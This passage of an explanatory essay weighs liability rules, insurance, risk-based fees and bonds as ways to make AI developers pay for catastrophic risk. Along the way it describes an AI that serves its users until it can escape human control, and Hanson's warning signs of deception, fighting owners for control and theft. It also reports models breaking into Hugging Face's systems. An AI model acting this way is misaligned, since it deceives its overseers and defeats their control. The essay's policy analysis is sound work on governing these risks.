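| $1 trillion (the limit Weil assumes) | $10 trillion | $1 quadrillion | 110,000 |

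Punitive damages for near misses could greatly strengthen a company's incentive to avoid extinction risks, even though they could not charge it the full cost of those risks. Charging the full cost would require 110,000 near misses for every extinction, which nobody expects. Suppose a company with $250 billion creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone. Under ordinary liability, its average loss is $2.5 million. If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, it also faces a 1 percent chance of a lawsuit that could take everything it has, which adds an average loss of $2.5 billion. That is 1,000 times the original incentive, though far below the $1.1 trillion that the risk would cost society on average.

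#### Disasters without warning

Some disasters might have no near misses. Weil describes an AI system that understands its situation well enough to serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. If developers expected failures of this kind, the threat of punitive damages would do little to make them careful.

In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil acknowledges this as one of the main weaknesses. Weil sees no strong reason to think that warnings are unlikely, but suggests that if they are, governments might need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which suggests that some dangerous behavior does appear first in smaller incidents. The break-in is weak evidence about more capable systems, which might be better at hiding their intentions.

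Developers could also prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. For example, they might train a system to avoid the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits while leaving its more dangerous tendencies in place. Weil would award more punitive damages when the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. The jury would then also have to estimate how much those precautions would have reduced the larger risk, which may be even harder than its first estimate.

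In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that courts could do this well. Trout expects their estimates to be inconsistent and to miss much of the available information, and thinks companies might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research.

Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. Individual juries' errors matter little if they average out, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. This is a good answer to random errors, but nobody could easily check whether juries' estimates were consistently too high or too low for a disaster that had never happened.

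#### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical version in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. Hanson argues that for every such disaster there are probably many near misses in which the system tries to deceive its owners or take control and fails. Owners would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, and would have to carry insurance. The damages would be

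$$D = (M + H) \times F^N$$

Here *H* is the harm to victims, and *N* is now the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm. Hanson lists eight:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control
- it stole other people's property

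Hanson leaves *M* and *F* for policymakers to choose. Suppose *M* is $1 million and *F* is 3. The clinical trial caused $10 million of harm and might show three of the signs: agency, deception and negligent monitoring. Damages would then be ($10 million + $1 million) × 3³, or about $300 million. With all eight signs, damages would be about $72 billion. Doubling *F* to 6 would raise these amounts to $2.4 billion and more than $18 trillion.

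The formula would make awards more predictable than if juries had to estimate the chance of catastrophe. But it might encourage secrecy, because a developer that caught its own system stealing or fighting for control would have a strong reason to hide it. California's requirement to report serious incidents reduces this problem only if someone can detect the incidents that developers hide.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, commented, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping."

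### Charging before anything goes wrong

A fee that developers pay in advance doesn't depend on near misses or on courts still functioning after a disaster. Trout proposes a compulsory government insurance program for developers that train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk and cost of various disasters.

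#### Pricing the risk

Trout wants these fees to reflect risk better than those of earlier programs. The government used to charge nuclear plants a fixed amount per unit of maximum power output, so an operator could reduce its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

The government would estimate how bad each disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers themselves, about how likely it was. To encourage honest answers, it would use a method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted:

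$$\text{score for an answer} = \log\left(\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{share that people predicted would give it}}\right)$$

If people predict that 10 percent of respondents will put the chance of a disaster above 1 in 1,000, but 20 percent do, the respondents who gave that answer get a positive score. Someone who believes the risk is high usually expects that belief to be more common than other people expect it to be, so answering honestly seems the best way to earn a high score. The method also rewards respondents for accurately predicting others' answers.

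Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without its own answer and making sure most respondents are independent experts. However, the method can reveal only what experts honestly believe, so if they are all wrong about an unprecedented disaster, the fee will be wrong too.

The government could spend the fees before a disaster happens. Trout would put part of them into safety research, through a matching scheme that favors projects with many supporters. In the scheme's standard form, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would get $16 million, of which the government would add $12 million. The government would add nothing if one developer gave the whole $4 million.

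#### If the government cannot pay either

Like insurers, the US government could not pay for a civilization-scale disaster, and Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. But the fee can still discourage dangerous training runs, because the government would base it on the estimated harm, not on what it could pay afterward.

The objection is more serious for Stetler's proposal, which relies on insurance payments. It has three tiers:

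1. Developers must buy private liability insurance.
2. An industry pool covers recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe.
3. Federally backed reinsurance covers extreme losses.

An insurer charges only for losses up to its policy's limit, and it would pay nothing after extinction because nobody would be left to make a claim. The same is true of a government reinsurer that sets premiums in the ordinary way, so premiums would leave out most of the harm from the worst disasters.

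Stetler's scheme could still reduce risk, because developers would have to meet safety standards to get cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly argues that a government can demand better security and more openness in return for promising in advance to pay for extreme losses. It adds that the US nuclear program has earned the government a modest profit. But no American accident has come close to using up the program's private money, so the profit doesn't show that the government charged enough for an extreme disaster.

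*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that government schemes can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits, and can encourage companies to take more risk. Weil similarly argues that the nuclear model's cap on liability suits a scheme for compensating victims but not one for preventing catastrophes.

Trout's strongest answer is that governments already provide this insurance for free. They cannot convincingly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse, so companies can expect some public help regardless of the law. A fee based on risk would at least make companies pay for that help. This answer supports Trout's proposal better than it supports a proposal that protects developers and charges them a flat fee.

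Reti and Weil's proposed catastrophe bonds would also make developers pay before a disaster, but the payments would depend on how much investors could lose.

#### Apocalypse insurance

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has suggested what he calls apocalypse insurance, under which a developer would have to compensate everyone in advance for putting their lives at risk, instead of paying the government. This avoids the first premise of the argument, because people would receive the money while they were still alive.

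One reader of *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* estimated the cost of such insurance using a forecast that AI had a 0.38 percent chance of causing an apocalypse by 2100. If the world is worth 20 times its yearly output and developers spread the payments over 77 years, they would owe about $100 billion a year. That is about $12 per person and nearly as much as Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

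The reader pointed out that this calculation leaves out the value of human life. With the $110 quadrillion figure instead, the bill would be about $5.4 trillion a year, or 50 times the two companies' revenue. The companies could not pay it, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

Readers raised two other problems. Some people might refuse any amount of money to accept a serious risk of death, and a single refusal could block the project if everyone had to agree. Developers might also offer to pay with a share of the wealth that advanced AI would create. A company that had planned to keep 10 percent of that wealth could promise to keep only 9 percent and continue as before without spending any money.

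Soares agreed that the proposal left out many details and said it was not meant as a finished policy. Soares was making the moral argument that risking other people's lives without being able to pay for the damage is an indirect form of theft. The practical problems don't refute that principle, but they make it hard to turn the principle into a fee that a company could pay and a government could collect.

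### Evidence from environmental bonds

Costanza and Perrings (1990) addressed a similar problem with pollution in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*. They proposed that companies that might damage the environment post a bond large enough to cover the possible damage. A company could get its money back if the damage did not occur, which would give it a reason to study the risks and develop cleaner methods.

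In reply, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, drew on research about employees who post bonds to guarantee that they will work hard, and identified three limits to bonding schemes. *Ecological Economics* published a version of the paper in 1993.

- **Limited funds.** A worker may be unable to afford a bond large enough to guarantee good behavior, and so may a company.
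- **Moral hazard.** The party that keeps a forfeited bond may have a reason to claim a breach that never happened.
- **Legal restrictions.** The law may limit the penalties that a contract can impose.

The first limit is often severe. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001) cites a US Environmental Protection Agency study of 40 medium-sized waste disposal companies. For 37 of them, the estimated cost of meeting their obligations exceeded the company's net worth.

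Boyd nevertheless strongly defends bonding rules because the alternative is often worse. Without them, many companies go bankrupt, close or abandon their sites. Boyd reports an estimated 190,000 abandoned underground petroleum tanks in the United States, and one study found that a federal fund for cleaning up oil spills had recovered only 19 percent of its spending from those responsible.

An insurer or surety that guarantees a bond also has its own reasons to monitor the company's behavior. Boyd concludes that existing rules have significantly improved deterrence and cost recovery, although some require too little money or accept weak guarantees.

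Partial cover can be a sensible choice. Davis and Yang (2021), in *Why don't environmental bonds fully cover reclamation costs?*, show that a government maximizing its revenue from mining and drilling may reasonably require a bond smaller than the full cleanup cost. Presumably a very large bond would drive away some companies whose taxes and royalties are worth more to the government than the extra protection.

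Smith (2022) also points out that if a bond for a dangerous activity is large enough and lasts long enough, only some companies will have the resources for that activity. A $10 billion bond could exclude most small AI developers but not Anthropic or Alphabet. This would reduce risk if the richest developers were also the most careful, but they may not be.

The environmental evidence applies best to AI harms of similar size. The cost of cleaning up a landfill falls within a known range, and the surety, the court and the regulator all still exist afterward. A guarantor cannot solve the problem of limited funds when the harm exceeds its own capital.

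### Developers beyond the reach of the rules

Bonds and fees affect only the developers who have to pay them, so if one country imposed high costs, development could move to another. A foreign developer could still owe damages to people it harmed in the first country, but Weil notes that they might be unable to collect if the developer had few assets there. A treaty could help countries enforce each other's court judgments, though Weil doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

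A country could instead require a bond from every company that sells AI services there, wherever the company is based. The United States already requires proof of financial responsibility from foreign ships as well as American ones. An American bond requirement would work for companies that wanted American customers, but not for those that released their models free online or sold them only in other countries.

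In *Foom Liability* (2023), a reply to Hanson, the investor Peter McCluskey supports requiring the most ambitious AI developers worldwide to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance. McCluskey guesses that this would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive. It could still restrain the developers McCluskey worries about most, who are overconfident about safety but would respond to the cost of a medium-sized accident. Where such a developer saw no danger, an insurer might see a 5 percent chance of a minor war and charge for that risk.

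But even if countries agreed on such a requirement, McCluskey sees a 55 percent chance that developers would find ways around it. Some countries might accept policies from insurers that could never pay. The rule might then delay dangerous AI by one to five years but leave more of the work to reckless developers, and McCluskey is unsure whether this would make people safer overall. McCluskey gives the requirement only a 5 percent chance of an important safety benefit, but considers that worthwhile because the danger is so large.

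Some people would ignore even a bond that applied to them. Governments can often exempt themselves from liability, and Weil expects officials to care more about political consequences than financial ones. A terrorist who steals a model may not care about money. A developer might believe that success would make it too powerful for any court to punish.

Requiring the money in advance helps with some of these cases, because a developer that flees after an accident cannot take back a bond that somebody else holds. But losing the bond won't deter a developer that expects either to control most of the world's wealth or to be dead. Weil would forbid developers to release a potentially dangerous system unless they had enough insurance, or enough capital of their own, to cover the risk. To stop a developer that did not care about losing its money, the government would have to be able to detect and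 block the release, and Weil accepts that this is partly advance regulation.
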